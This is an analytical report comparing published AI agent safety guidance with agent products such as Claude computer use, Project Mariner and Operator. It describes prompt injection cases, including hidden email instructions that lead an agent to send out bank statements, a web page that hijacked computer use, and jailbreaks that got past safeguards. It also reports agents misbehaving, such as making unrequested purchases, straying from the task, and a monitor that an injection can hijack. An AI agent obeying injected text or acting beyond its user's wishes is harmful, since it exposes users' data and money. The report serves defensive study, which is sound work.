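# Published Agent Safety Guidance Compared with the Agent Products Developers Launched, 2024 to 2025

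## The guidance and how to compare products with it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with limited direct supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent plans a step, takes it, checks the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes or needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes roughly this loop. For example, an agent handling receipts from a business trip would read each photo, pull out the amount and the vendor, and submit the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flagged a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

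From October 2024, several large developers released agents of this kind to customers. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced computer use, which lets its Claude model operate software through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Anthropic offered the feature to outside developers as a public beta and warned that it was still experimental. In December, Pichai's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* announced Google's Project Mariner, an experimental extension for the Chrome browser; MobileSyrup (2024) covered the news on 11 December. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) followed in January 2025, announcing an agent that orders groceries and fills in forms in its own browser. Microsoft's Copilot agents and Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, were also launched during this period.

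The same companies also published advice on keeping agents safe. OpenAI published its guidance in December 2023, ten months before Anthropic's computer use beta. The guidance is a good standard for judging computer use, Mariner and Operator because it predates all three and is organized by practice. It has gaps, and the largest concerns a kind of attack that all three products have had to deal with.

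That attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file to redirect the agent against its user's wishes. It works because the model takes in the user's request and the page's text together, so it can treat a sentence on the page as an order. In one example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), an attacker plants text in an apartment listing, and the agent recommends that apartment regardless of the user's criteria. In another, a user tells the agent to deal with the overnight email, and instructions in one message cause it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

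Attackers have since become subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from 2025 that reads like a note about restructuring paperwork. Partway down, the sender tells the recipient's AI assistant that it has full authority to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the email worked half the time. OpenAI concluded that filters don't usually catch messages like this one, and that designers should limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The company's security chief called prompt injection “a frontier, unsolved security problem” in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in October 2025.

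### Three parties and a plane ticket

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, the OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from December 2023, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree and doesn't draw a line between agents and other AI systems. Agenticness has four components: how difficult and varied the system's goals are, how complicated its surroundings are, how well it copes with the unexpected, and how much it can do without human help. A car that drives itself under certain conditions scores higher on the last component than a car whose driver holds the wheel throughout. The paper says that a system may need additional precautions as its agenticness increases.

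They then name three parties with some power over what an agent does. The model developer trains the model, which broadly sets what it can do and how it behaves. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, including its standing instructions, tools and interface. The user gives the agent its particular task.

One company can hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of Operator, because it trained the underlying model and runs the product. In the white paper's example of an outside firm that builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's model and tools, OpenAI is the developer and shares the deployer's role with that firm. The white paper does not present the roles as a fixed allocation of blame. It suggests that, for an agent that makes medical diagnoses, more of the responsibility may fall on the user when the user is a hospital doctor, and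 more on the deployer when the agent is a consumer app.

The paper uses an example to show why the roles matter. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have prevented this by making the model more reliable. The deployer could have required explicit approval before the agent acted. The user could have refused to let a system with a reputation for unreliability make purchases. The airline could have required a human to consent to the sale. Because each of them could have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others, and perhaps nobody fixes the problem.

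Shavit (2024), in *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about the paper, concluded that everyone should agree beforehand on what each party has to do. After an accident, one can then look for the party that didn't do it. Shavit added that a human has to be answerable in any case, and cited Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline argued in court that the chatbot was responsible, but the judge disagreed.

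### The seven practices

Shavit and colleagues offer seven practices, and most of them translate into something that an outsider can look for in a product.

The white paper says that the deployer or the user should find out whether an agent can do a job before relying on it. This is difficult partly because errors accumulate over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of one another, it will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. One remedy is to test the subtasks separately. An early customer of OpenAI had an agent that troubleshoots problems on Amazon's cloud service, and wrote one set of tests for gathering information, another for calculations and another for reasoning. Where there are too many subtasks to cover, the white paper suggests starting with risky actions such as financial transactions.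 It also recommends testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use, because an agent that handles each subtask well may still fail when it has to combine them. For a product, the relevant evidence is a published test of the finished agent on the tasks that its maker advertises, preferably with error rates for the riskiest ones.

The paper says that such testing is immature and that deployers may have to rely on other safeguards in the meantime, mainly limits on what the agent may do and a requirement that it ask first. Some decisions are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, and the user should authorise these before the agent acts. In a product this usually appears as a confirmation prompt, which pauses the agent until the user approves a specific action. The deployer should rule out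 some other actions altogether, such as controlling weapons. To prevent an agent from running unattended for longer than anyone intended, the deployer can make it time out periodically until a person has reviewed it and let it continue. It is fairly easy to check whether a product's agent stops before it pays, is blocked from forbidden tasks and times out.

An agent might get around a limit on its actions by emailing a person and persuading them to act for it, so the white paper recommends network controls that confine the agent to monitored channels. Approval is worth little if users can't tell what they are approving, and the white paper leaves open how to fix this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, says the reviewer should see the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination of anything the agent sends.

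The model developer is mainly responsible for an agent's default behaviour. Users never spell out everything they want, so the model needs some common-sense assumptions, such as “users prefer if I don't spend their money”. Where instructions run out, the agent should lean towards the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal, and it should ask when it is unsure what the user means. One can check a product against this guidance by giving the agent a vague instruction and seeing whether it asks a question or makes a purchase. This is harder to establish from a company's documents than the presence of a confirmation prompt, because the behaviour comes from training and may vary from one occasion to the next. Shavit and colleagues also note that constant requests for information make an agent tiresome and can intrude on privacy.

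The fourth practice, legibility, means that the user can see what the agent is doing and why. Its most concrete recommendation is a ledger in which the deployer shows the user the actions the agent has taken. A ledger slows the agent down less than approval does, so it can cover far more actions. However, actions that the user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval beforehand. For example, a product that lists a sent email in its history has a ledger, but the user cannot unsend the email.

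The authors also suggest letting users read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and whatever the agent receives from its tools, where a user might notice an outsider's attempt at manipulation. They warn against trusting the reasoning too far, because early research had found that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down. An agent may also produce thousands of words per action, more than a user can keep up with.

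Automatic monitoring uses a second AI system, the monitor, which can keep up with the agent, read its reasoning and actions, and check them against the user's goals. Shavit and colleagues called this in many ways the most promising of the seven. If the same model does both jobs, running costs may double, and they rise further if the monitor reasons at length about everything it reads. A smaller monitor costs less but may miss more, and Shavit and colleagues foresee that deployers who compete on price will feel pressure to skimp on monitoring. Somebody may also have to store sensitive sessions. The most awkward problem is that an injected instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor when the monitor reads it, so the attack goes unreported. Besides checking whether a product has a monitor, anyone comparing products will therefore want to know what the monitor looks for, how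 often it misses problems, and whether it can pause the agent or only warn.

Attributability protects people who never chose to deal with an agent. If a criminal uses one for a scam, the victim needs a way to trace it back to the criminal. Shavit and colleagues propose that each running agent carry a unique identifier, comparable to a business registration, with information about the user and others who are accountable for it. Anonymity would remain available in many circumstances, but where money or private data is at stake, a third party such as a bank could demand the identifier before proceeding. In the talk, Shavit suggested that an agent could prove its identity by signing a message with a private cryptographic key, perhaps using the certificate system that websites already rely on. An outsider can check whether a shop or bank can tell that its visitor is an agent, and on whose behalf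 it acts. OpenAI's 2026 guide tells companies to give agents identities distinct from those of their employees. That should help inside a firm, but it does little for a stranger who encounters an agent on the open web.

Shavit and colleagues describe interruptibility as the user's ability to shut down an agent at any time, either entirely or for one category of actions (by revoking its access to financial credentials, for example). The agent should not be able to obstruct the shutdown, which should also stop any other agents it has started. If the user is unwilling or unable to act, the deployer and the data centre operator serve as backstops. In consumer products, the nearest equivalents are a stop button and takeover, where the user takes control of the browser or computer from the agent.

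Stopping an agent without leaving problems behind is harder than just stopping it. Suppose an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent two invitations when its user turns it off. The white paper recommends that the agent set up a script in advance to tell those two people that the meeting may not happen. This is hard to do, and the white paper predicts that it will get harder as agents' tasks grow more complicated. OpenAI later pointed out that ending a task may leave in force an access token that another service already holds, while revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. A company that wants control over its agents needs to be able to both end tasks and revoke credentials.

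### What the white paper leaves open

Shavit and colleagues present the practices as “an initial outline of approaches” rather than a standard. They warn that all seven together would not remove the risks of the AI systems of 2023, let alone the catastrophic risks that more advanced systems might pose. They word many of the recommendations with “could” or “may” and list open questions after each practice.

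The most serious omission is hijacking. The white paper states that none of its seven practices covers the security of agents against attackers, although it describes this as likely to be a significant challenge. Shavit made the same point in the talk, with prompt injection as the example. Monitoring and legibility touch on the problem, but the white paper has no proper counterpart to a product's defences against injection, so these have to be compared with later documents. Those include *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, May 2025) and Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025).

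The paper's most relevant open question for consumer products is how to keep user approval from becoming a “rubber stamp”. Users who must approve many actions have to decide on each one quickly, so they think less about it. The paper mentions minimum review times as a possible remedy, and it also asks how to measure whether human oversight is meaningful. Researchers have since gathered some evidence on these questions, and the answers affect how much credit a product deserves for its confirmation prompts.

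OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023) opened on 14 December 2023 and offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for work on the white paper's questions, including when an action should need a user's approval and how to give users enough context to decide. Projects were to last three to eight months, and OpenAI planned to notify the winners on 9 February 2024. An eight-month project that began the next day would have ended in October 2024, the month Anthropic launched computer use.

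### Dates, authors and addressees

After that, guidance sometimes moved ahead of products and sometimes fell behind them. By the time Anthropic published its framework, OpenAI had already merged Operator into a successor, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes.

| Date | Kind | What appeared | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Guidance | Seven practices from Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI | Model developers, deployers and users |
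| 22 October 2024 | Product | Computer use from Anthropic, in public beta | Outside developers |
| 11 December 2024 | Product | Google's Project Mariner, a research prototype | Trusted testers |
| 23 January 2025 | Product | Operator from OpenAI, a research preview | Pro subscribers in the United States |
| May 2025 | Guidance | Agent security paper from Díaz and colleagues at Google | Builders of AI systems, Google included |
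| 17 July 2025 | Product | ChatGPT agent from OpenAI | ChatGPT users |
| August 2025 | Guidance | Agent framework from Anthropic | Anthropic itself, and other developers as a model |
| October 2025 | Product | OpenAI's Atlas browser | ChatGPT users |
| November 2025 | Guidance | Advice on prompt injection from OpenAI | Users |
| March 2026 | Guidance | Advice on designing agents from OpenAI | Builders of agents |
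| August 2026 | Guidance | Enterprise security guide from OpenAI | Companies that deploy agents |

A divergence is a point where a product omits, weakens or later withdraws a practice that published guidance recommends. A divergence needs explaining, but because the guidance was voluntary, it is a broken promise only if the company had committed to the practice.

A product may fall short of its developer's guidance because the guidance was published after the product launched. Google's security paper appeared five months after Project Mariner, and Anthropic's framework appeared ten months after computer use. In such cases, the gap may show only that the company's thinking changed. What the company did with the product after publishing the guidance is better evidence of whether it followed its own advice.

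Who wrote the guidance also matters, because a company that departs from its own advice has more to explain than one that departs from a competitor's. Companies also commit to their own guidance to different degrees. Anthropic made a soft commitment when it wrote that it aims to adhere to its principles when it develops agents. OpenAI's white paper contains nothing as direct about OpenAI's own products.

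A match between a product and the guidance doesn't prove that the company was following the guidance. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for that product, describes confirmation prompts, refusals and a monitor. The white paper had discussed all three, but the card never cites it. The card's acknowledgements include at least four of the white paper's authors (Sandhini Agarwal, Lama Ahmad, Alex Beutel and David Robinson), who may well have brought its ideas to the product, but the documents don't show whether they did.

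The easiest mistake in comparing a product with guidance is to misidentify whom the guidance addresses. Shavit and colleagues place most of the duty to ask for approval on the deployer. For Operator, the deployer is OpenAI. For computer use, Anthropic supplied the model and its interface, and outside developers built the products, so a missing confirmation prompt might be the outside developer's omission. Anthropic would still be responsible for the model's default behaviour and for what it told those developers. OpenAI's enterprise guide likewise sets out what a customer's security team ought to do and makes no promise about ChatGPT.

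Public documents also limit what anyone can conclude, because a product may have a control that its maker never described. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the independent AI Agent Index hosted at MIT, records what documentation is available for Anthropic's model and links its entries to sources. It is sensible to do the same when comparing products with the guidance, and safer to list a control that the documents don't mention as “not documented” rather than “absent”.

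Published figures need similar caution, especially the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection. Each company tests its own systems by its own methods, without independent verification, so a lower rate than another company's may reflect a safer agent or an easier test. A change in one company's figures on the same test is better evidence of a difference in safety.

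## Anthropic's Claude computer use, October 2024

Anthropic released computer use as a beta feature of its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. The feature ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and developers could also reach it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic did not release a consumer app for it. Anthropic said that companies including Asana, Canva, DoorDash and Replit were already trying it on tasks that took dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of steps. Replit was using it to build a feature that evaluates apps while its coding agent writes them. Companies that deployed computer use, such as Replit, were mostly responsible for adding controls.

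### The developer supplies the computer

Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, noted on launch day that Anthropic did not host a machine for Claude to work on. The developer's program sends Claude the user's task and a screenshot, and Claude replies with an action, such as typing text or clicking at specific pixel coordinates. The program carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until Claude replies without requesting an action.

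Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes pixel counting as the critical skill, because a model that can't count pixels can't give reliable mouse commands. Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training. The skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers expected. But Claude saw the screen as a series of screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them.

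Nothing happens on the computer until the developer's program carries out Claude's request, so the program can log the action, refuse it or hold it for approval. But the request may be only a pair of coordinates. A click there might open a menu or buy a plane ticket, and the program has to work out which before it can decide whether to ask for approval. A deployer who wanted approval before purchases, as Shavit and colleagues recommend, had to build a way to recognise purchases or tell Claude to stop and ask. Anthropic's launch posts don't mention training Claude to ask before it buys or sends something.

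Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the performance and safety report for the upgraded model, gives an example in which a user asks Claude to work through a long list of suppliers. For each one, Claude must copy the company's details from a spreadsheet into a request form, look up anything missing in a search portal, submit the form and check that it went through. Nobody reviews a form before Claude submits it. That may be reasonable for routine data entry, but the API would have handled a payment form the same way.

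### The recommended precautions and the demo

In the addendum, Anthropic recommended that developers guard against prompt injection by running the agent on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separated from the real one), limiting its access to sensitive data, restricting its internet access to the domains it needs, and having a person oversee sensitive tasks. By September 2025, Anthropic's documentation gave examples of decisions a person should confirm, including financial transactions, agreeing to terms of service and accepting cookies.

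All four were advice that the API did not enforce. It received screenshots and returned actions whether the screenshots came from an isolated test machine or an accountant's laptop. The closest thing to enforcement was the reference implementation, a working example Anthropic published on launch day for developers to try and adapt. Willison started it with a single command. It ran the Ubuntu operating system in a container, an isolated software environment, and showed a chat panel beside a live view of the desktop.

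In the blog post *Anthropic Computer Use*, Durner notes that the demo's desktop was separate from the user's own, and reproduces the demo's warning never to give it access to sensitive accounts or data. The standing instructions told Claude that it had internet access and should feel free to install applications. Claude could use the mouse and keyboard, run system commands and edit files.

The demo's central loop had no approval step and no limit on the number of rounds. *Claude Computer Use Demo*, a Japanese-language walkthrough, reproduces the code, which runs each action as soon as Claude requests it and returns the result.

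| Recommended precaution | What the launch demo did | Enforced by the demo? |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated virtual machine | Ran in a container with its own desktop | Yes, by default |
| Limited access to sensitive data | Displayed a warning | No |
| Internet access restricted to required domains | Gave Claude general internet access | No |
| Human in the loop for sensitive tasks | Let a person watch, but ran each action without asking | No |

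Anthropic's example left out the human check that Anthropic was recommending. The omission is understandable, because pausing before every click would have been easy to code but very tiresome to use, and pausing only before important clicks requires the program to recognise them. The demo was also a starting point for developers, not a finished product. Still, developers copy examples, and this one could have included at least a crude approval option.

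The sample loop in the September 2025 documentation stops after ten rounds by default, which is closer to the white paper's periodic time-outs, but Anthropic says the limit is there to avoid runaway API costs. Such a limit helps with oversight only if the program then shows somebody what the agent has done.

### What Anthropic supplied

Anthropic did some of the safety work itself, building internal test sets of prompt injection attacks and training the model on adversarial interactions. However, the addendum defines prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user, and says that the model had become better at recognising adversarial prompts “from a user”. With computer use, the more worrying attacker is a stranger who controls a web page the user visits. Anthropic acknowledged elsewhere that screenshots could expose Claude to such attacks, but the addendum doesn't make clear how far the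 training covered them and gives no attack success rate.

Anthropic acknowledged in its launch documentation that Claude would sometimes follow commands on a web page or in an image even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon demonstrated this. According to an update Willison added to his launch-day post, a short, plainly worded instruction on a web page was enough to hijack the agent. This one demonstration shows that an attacker did not need much sophistication, but not how often such attacks succeeded.

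Other safeguards addressed deliberate misuse by users. Anthropic's safety testers identified possible abuses including creating accounts or distributing content on a large scale, bypassing age checks, and filling in forms abusively. They judged none of these risks imminent. Anthropic developed classifiers that automatically identify when someone is using the computer use feature and whether harm is occurring.

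The US elections were two weeks away, so Anthropic also monitored requests for election-related activity. It set up systems to nudge Claude away from generating and posting social media content, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. These are soft task restrictions, and Anthropic published nothing on how often the nudges worked. Unlike the four precautions, they didn't depend on each developer to add them.

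The AI Agent Index lists the model's controls and guardrails as "Unknown". That seems too harsh, since Anthropic had described several of them publicly. But outsiders can't tell how much protection these safeguards gave without error rates or an account of what the classifiers do when they find something.

Anthropic also gave the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, two government testing bodies, access to the model before its release. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against harmful requests, but not computer use. The accompanying technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) lists the tools the institutes gave the model when they tested it as an agent. The model could run commands and Python scripts, edit files and analyse compiled programs, all through text, and had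 no screen to control.

The institutes therefore tested the model behind computer use, not the feature itself. They also warned against treating the results as an indication that the model was safe or appropriate to release. Anthropic says that independent red-teamers, outsiders who try to make a system misbehave, did test computer use, but it does not name them or report their findings separately in the addendum.

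### Suitability for the task

Anthropic was fairly open about how poorly computer use worked. It tested Claude on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in web and desktop software. Claude completed 14.9 per cent of the tasks using only screenshots and at most 15 steps per task. The next-best AI system using only screenshots scored just under 8 per cent, and people complete about 72 per cent.

Anthropic then improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps, and the success rate rose to 22 per cent. Because it made both changes together, the extra steps may account for only part of the gain. With these changes, Claude completed 41 per cent of the tasks in professional software but only 11 per cent of those that spanned several applications, which is the kind of work that makes an agent attractive.

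These figures don't show what happened when Claude failed. An agent that gives up and one that deletes the wrong file both count as failures, but the difference would matter a great deal to a deployer. Anthropic also didn't publish separate error rates for the riskiest actions, such as financial transactions.

While Anthropic staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording, and they lost all the footage. In another session, it broke off from a coding task and began looking through photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic called these errors amusing, and they did little harm. But the lost recording is a small example of the irreversible mistakes that a person should be able to prevent under the white paper's guidance.

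Anthropic's release partly followed the white paper's first practice. Anthropic tested the capability, published a poor score, described the feature as error-prone and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. This gave a careful developer enough information to conclude that computer use was unsuitable for most unsupervised work, but the developer still had to find out whether a particular product was reliable enough.

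### The case for releasing early

Anthropic justified releasing such an unreliable feature by appealing to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which assigns models to AI Safety Levels and requires stricter safeguards at higher levels. The company judged that the upgraded model, even with computer use, remained at Level 2 and needed no additional safeguards. Future models might pose catastrophic risks that require Level 3 or 4 safeguards, and computer use could make those risks worse. Anthropic thought it better to introduce computer use now and start dealing with its problems “before the stakes are too high” than to introduce it with a much more dangerous model.

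The argument assumes that computer use did not itself make the current model much more dangerous. Anthropic thought it mainly made existing skills easier to apply. In cybersecurity, for instance, it might help novices run attack scripts through a graphical interface, but Anthropic reasoned in the addendum that people who need this much help probably lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat. Given how often Claude failed at ordinary office tasks in October 2024, this seems right.

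The argument is less convincing about ordinary harm. Anthropic wrote that its chief concerns about computer use were present-day harms, while the Level 2 judgement is about catastrophic ones. If a prompt injection makes an agent send someone's private files to a thief, the finding that the model can't assist with a biological weapon does little to help that person. The person may also be a customer of the developer's product who never agreed to take part in an experiment. By September 2025 Anthropic was asking developers to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent, which is a reasonable answer if developers comply.

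Another possible objection is that Anthropic might have learned the same lessons from a smaller trial. Google did this seven weeks later, when it limited Project Mariner to trusted testers. But open access let independent researchers like Rehberger examine the feature immediately, and a closed trial might have missed some of the ways real customers use an agent.

Both institutes found that they could routinely get around the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the findings on biology and safeguards raised “alarming questions about the state of AI safety”. This criticism was not aimed at computer use, but it matters there too, because an agent is easier to misuse if users can get around its safeguards.

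### Changes by 2026

Despite Anthropic's early start, Claude was still vulnerable to prompt injection more than fifteen months after the beta began. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. With safeguards on and 200 attempts allowed, attackers succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time.

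Attack success rates then fell sharply. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later Anthropic safety report, gives a single-attempt rate of 0.43 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with the same 17.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. For Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. This is real progress, and experience with the beta may well have contributed to it, but the figures don't distinguish the effect of that experience from the effects of better models and training.

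Anthropic also expanded the built-in protection. By September 2025 it was running classifiers that looked for injections in screenshots and steered Claude to ask the user before its next action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation from October 2026 describes classifiers that steer Claude to check whether a suspicious instruction came from the user. They are on by default, but a customer can ask Anthropic to turn them off, for example if no one is available to answer. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) adds that the classifiers do not run for developers who write their own screenshot and click tools instead of using the official one.

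Computer use is now generally available on Anthropic's own API and on Google Cloud, but the four precautions are still advice. One of them has become harder to follow. Claude can now return several actions in one response, which could complete a multistep operation in a single turn, so Anthropic tells developers who use human confirmation to place the check before each action. In its 2026 advice, Anthropic calls user confirmation before irreversible actions “the single most effective mitigation against prompt injection”, but developers still have to add it themselves. Anthropic's software kit will run an approval function if they supply one.

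## Google's Project Mariner and agents in Chrome

Anthropic left most of the controls on computer use to outside developers. Google kept those controls for Project Mariner because it both trained the model and built the Chrome extension that ran it. If Mariner bought something without asking the user, Google could not blame another company for leaving out a confirmation prompt.

Mariner read the pixels on the screen along with the text, code, images and forms that make up a web page, whereas Claude had only screenshots. Mariner succeeded 83.5 per cent of the time on WebVoyager, a benchmark of end-to-end tasks on real websites. Claude's 14.9 per cent on OSWorld isn't comparable, because OSWorld also covers desktop software. In the announcement, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind acknowledged that Mariner was slow and not always accurate.

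### The active-tab rule

The December 2024 prototype could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab. It asked for final confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as a purchase. Reporters covering the launch said it would not enter card details, accept cookies or agree to terms of service. Mariner could therefore fill a shopping basket, but the user had to enter the card details. The confirmation still mattered on sites that had the user's card on file.

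The active-tab rule helped users supervise Mariner more than its wording suggests. Mariner could act only in the active tab, so it could not continue if the user switched to another. Users had to keep the task on screen until it was finished, and they would probably notice if the agent chose the wrong brand of flour or went to an unrelated site. The rule also stopped a hijacked agent from working unseen in a background tab, such as one where the user had left their email open.

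The rule couldn't ensure that users watched the agent, since they could start a task and walk away. Those who did watch saved little time, because the agent was slow. That is acceptable for a research prototype given to trusted testers, but few people would pay for a product that worked this way.

Google said it was working to defend against prompt injection by making the model put the user's instructions ahead of any it found in emails, documents or websites. The announcement gave no attack success rate, so it doesn't show how much progress Google had made.

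### Ten tasks at once

Google dropped the active-tab rule within six months. In May 2025, Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* announced that Mariner could handle up to ten tasks at a time, including bookings and purchases. The tasks ran in browsers on virtual machines, which left the user's own browser free. Google opened this version to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States.

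Some of the advertised tasks involved private accounts. In one example on Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page, the agent finds a recent furniture order in an email inbox and looks for someone on Taskrabbit to assemble it. In another, it reads a family recipe in Google Drive and adds the missing ingredients to an Instacart basket.

A user who divides their attention evenly among ten simultaneous ten-minute tasks sees only one minute of each. Google needed something to replace the supervision that the active-tab rule had provided, and by March 2026 Google's *How to use Project Mariner* described several controls that partly replaced it.

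The closest substitute was a live view of each task with a written list of the agent's steps, where the user could pause, resume, cancel or take over the task. These controls work at least as well as closing a tab, but only if the user is watching the right task when it goes wrong.

For the other nine tasks, Google relied on a list headed "Needs attention". When Mariner needed the user's input, it paused the task, added it to the list and waited for an answer. In the prototype, the user watched and decided when to step in, whereas in the new version the agent decided when to ask the user. This works well for problems the agent can recognise, such as a missing date or a password box, but not for mistakes it doesn't notice, such as booking a flight for the wrong Friday.

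Users could also replay a task, while it ran or afterwards. The replay resembles the ledger of actions in OpenAI's white paper, and like the ledger it comes too late to prevent a mistake. It showed a blank screen for any period when the user had taken over, so it didn't record passwords the user typed. This mattered because users could share a replay with anyone who had the link.

Mariner could also learn a task from a narrated screen recording. It turned the recording into a list of steps, which the user could edit before running the task. Reviewing a plan once, without time pressure, may be a better use of a person's attention than approving each click, though the plan could become outdated if the website changes its layout.

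Google had loosened one restriction by then. The 2024 prototype would not accept terms of service, but according to the help page, Mariner aims to ask for confirmation before doing so or finalising a financial transaction. For passwords and payment details, it might ask the user to take over. Google warned that Mariner might fail to ask for confirmation or to recognise a prohibited task, and told users to supervise it closely when a task was important or involved sensitive accounts. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the product is designed to run ten tasks while its user does something else.

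### What Google told other developers

Also in May 2025, Díaz and colleagues published Google's guidance on agent security, which doesn't mention Mariner. They address anyone who builds agents, but they also write that Google is “implementing” the approach they recommend. This is a firmer statement about a developer's own conduct than anything in OpenAI's seven practices, though they don't promise that every Google agent has every safeguard.

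The paper focuses on two kinds of harm. An agent may take a “rogue action”, which includes obeying an injected instruction and misunderstanding its user. For example, an agent asked to email Mike about a project might pick the wrong Mike. An agent may also disclose private information, perhaps by putting it in the address of a web page that an attacker controls.

Díaz and colleagues propose three principles:

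- **Human controllers.** Every agent should answer to specific people, and the system must be able to tell their instructions from anything else the agent reads. The system should require explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising significant financial transactions or changing security settings.
- **Limited powers.** An agent should have only the permissions that its current task needs. An agent helping with creative writing, for instance, should not be able to delete files during that task. It should never be able to extend its own permissions, and users should be able to inspect and revoke them.
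- **Observable actions.** The system should log what the agent received, which tools it used and what it produced, and ideally its reasoning. It should also record whether each kind of action only reads information or changes something.

The first principle is hard to satisfy because, as the paper acknowledges, current models don't rigorously separate a user's instructions from other text. The paper therefore favors combining the model with fixed rules over relying on the model alone, and most of its argument concerns how to do this.

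The fixed rules belong in what Google calls a policy engine, ordinary software outside the model that intercepts each action before it happens. In the paper's example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Such a rule is predictable and easy to test, and an attacker can't change its limit by manipulating the model. But a simple rule takes little account of context, so it can't distinguish an agent that reads a document and sends an email because the user wanted it to from one that does the same thing to help an attacker steal the document.

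Models are better at that kind of distinction. Developers can train the agent on examples of attacks, have a smaller model look for suspicious instructions, or have a model predict whether a plan will end badly. All of these can fail against a new attack, and the authors consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. Their solution combines rules that limit the worst outcome with models that handle cases the rule writers didn't foresee.

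This is persuasive but hard to apply on the open web, because a rule about purchases works only if the software can identify them. That is easy when an agent uses a dedicated payment tool and states the amount. When the agent clicks a button on an unfamiliar shop's website, other software has to determine what the button does. That software may well be another model, in which case the rule is only as reliable as that model's classifications.

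Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (April 2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, argued that assistants need limits because greater autonomy brings a greater risk of accidents from unclear or misread instructions. Google wrote in May 2025 that a large research project on the ethics of advanced assistants, apparently this one, continued to inform its products. It is hard to trace any particular control in Mariner back to the paper.

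### Gemini computer use for developers

Google also brought Mariner's computer use abilities to outside developers through the Gemini API. As with Anthropic's version, the model proposes actions and the developer's program carries them out.

Google does more than Anthropic to help the program recognise an important click, such as one that buys a plane ticket. Google's *Computer Use* documentation from October 2026 explains that each action comes with a short statement of intent, such as clicking the search box to enter a destination, so the developer has more than a pair of coordinates to go on. An internal safety system can also mark the action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation, based on seven categories that include financial transactions, communication, account creation and legal agreements.

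The documentation also offers sample instructions on when the agent should ask the user for confirmation. The agent should do all the preparation and stop just before the final step. To send money, for example, it enters the recipient and the amount, then asks before clicking “Send”. The user then has one decision to make, with all the details on screen. Asking at the last step protects the user less on a malicious page, which can read what the agent types into a form before anyone submits it.

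But Google can't make the developer's program show the question to anybody. The program simply reports that the user agreed. In the documentation's Python example, the function meant to get the user's approval prints the reason for the request and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. This is clearly a placeholder, and Google tells developers in the accompanying text to prompt the user. Still, if anyone copied the code unchanged, every request for confirmation would be approved automatically. Anthropic's launch demo had a similar problem.

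Developers can switch off some of the safety categories, which is reasonable for, say, a program that archives old log files and would otherwise ask permission to move each one. Google also offers a prompt injection detector that scans screenshots for hidden instructions and blocks the agent when it finds them, but developers have to turn it on. Anthropic's equivalent is on unless a customer asks to have it removed. Google's default is harder to defend than the optional safety categories, because the inexperienced developers who probably need the detector most are the least likely to change a default.

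### Auto browse: takeover and confirmation

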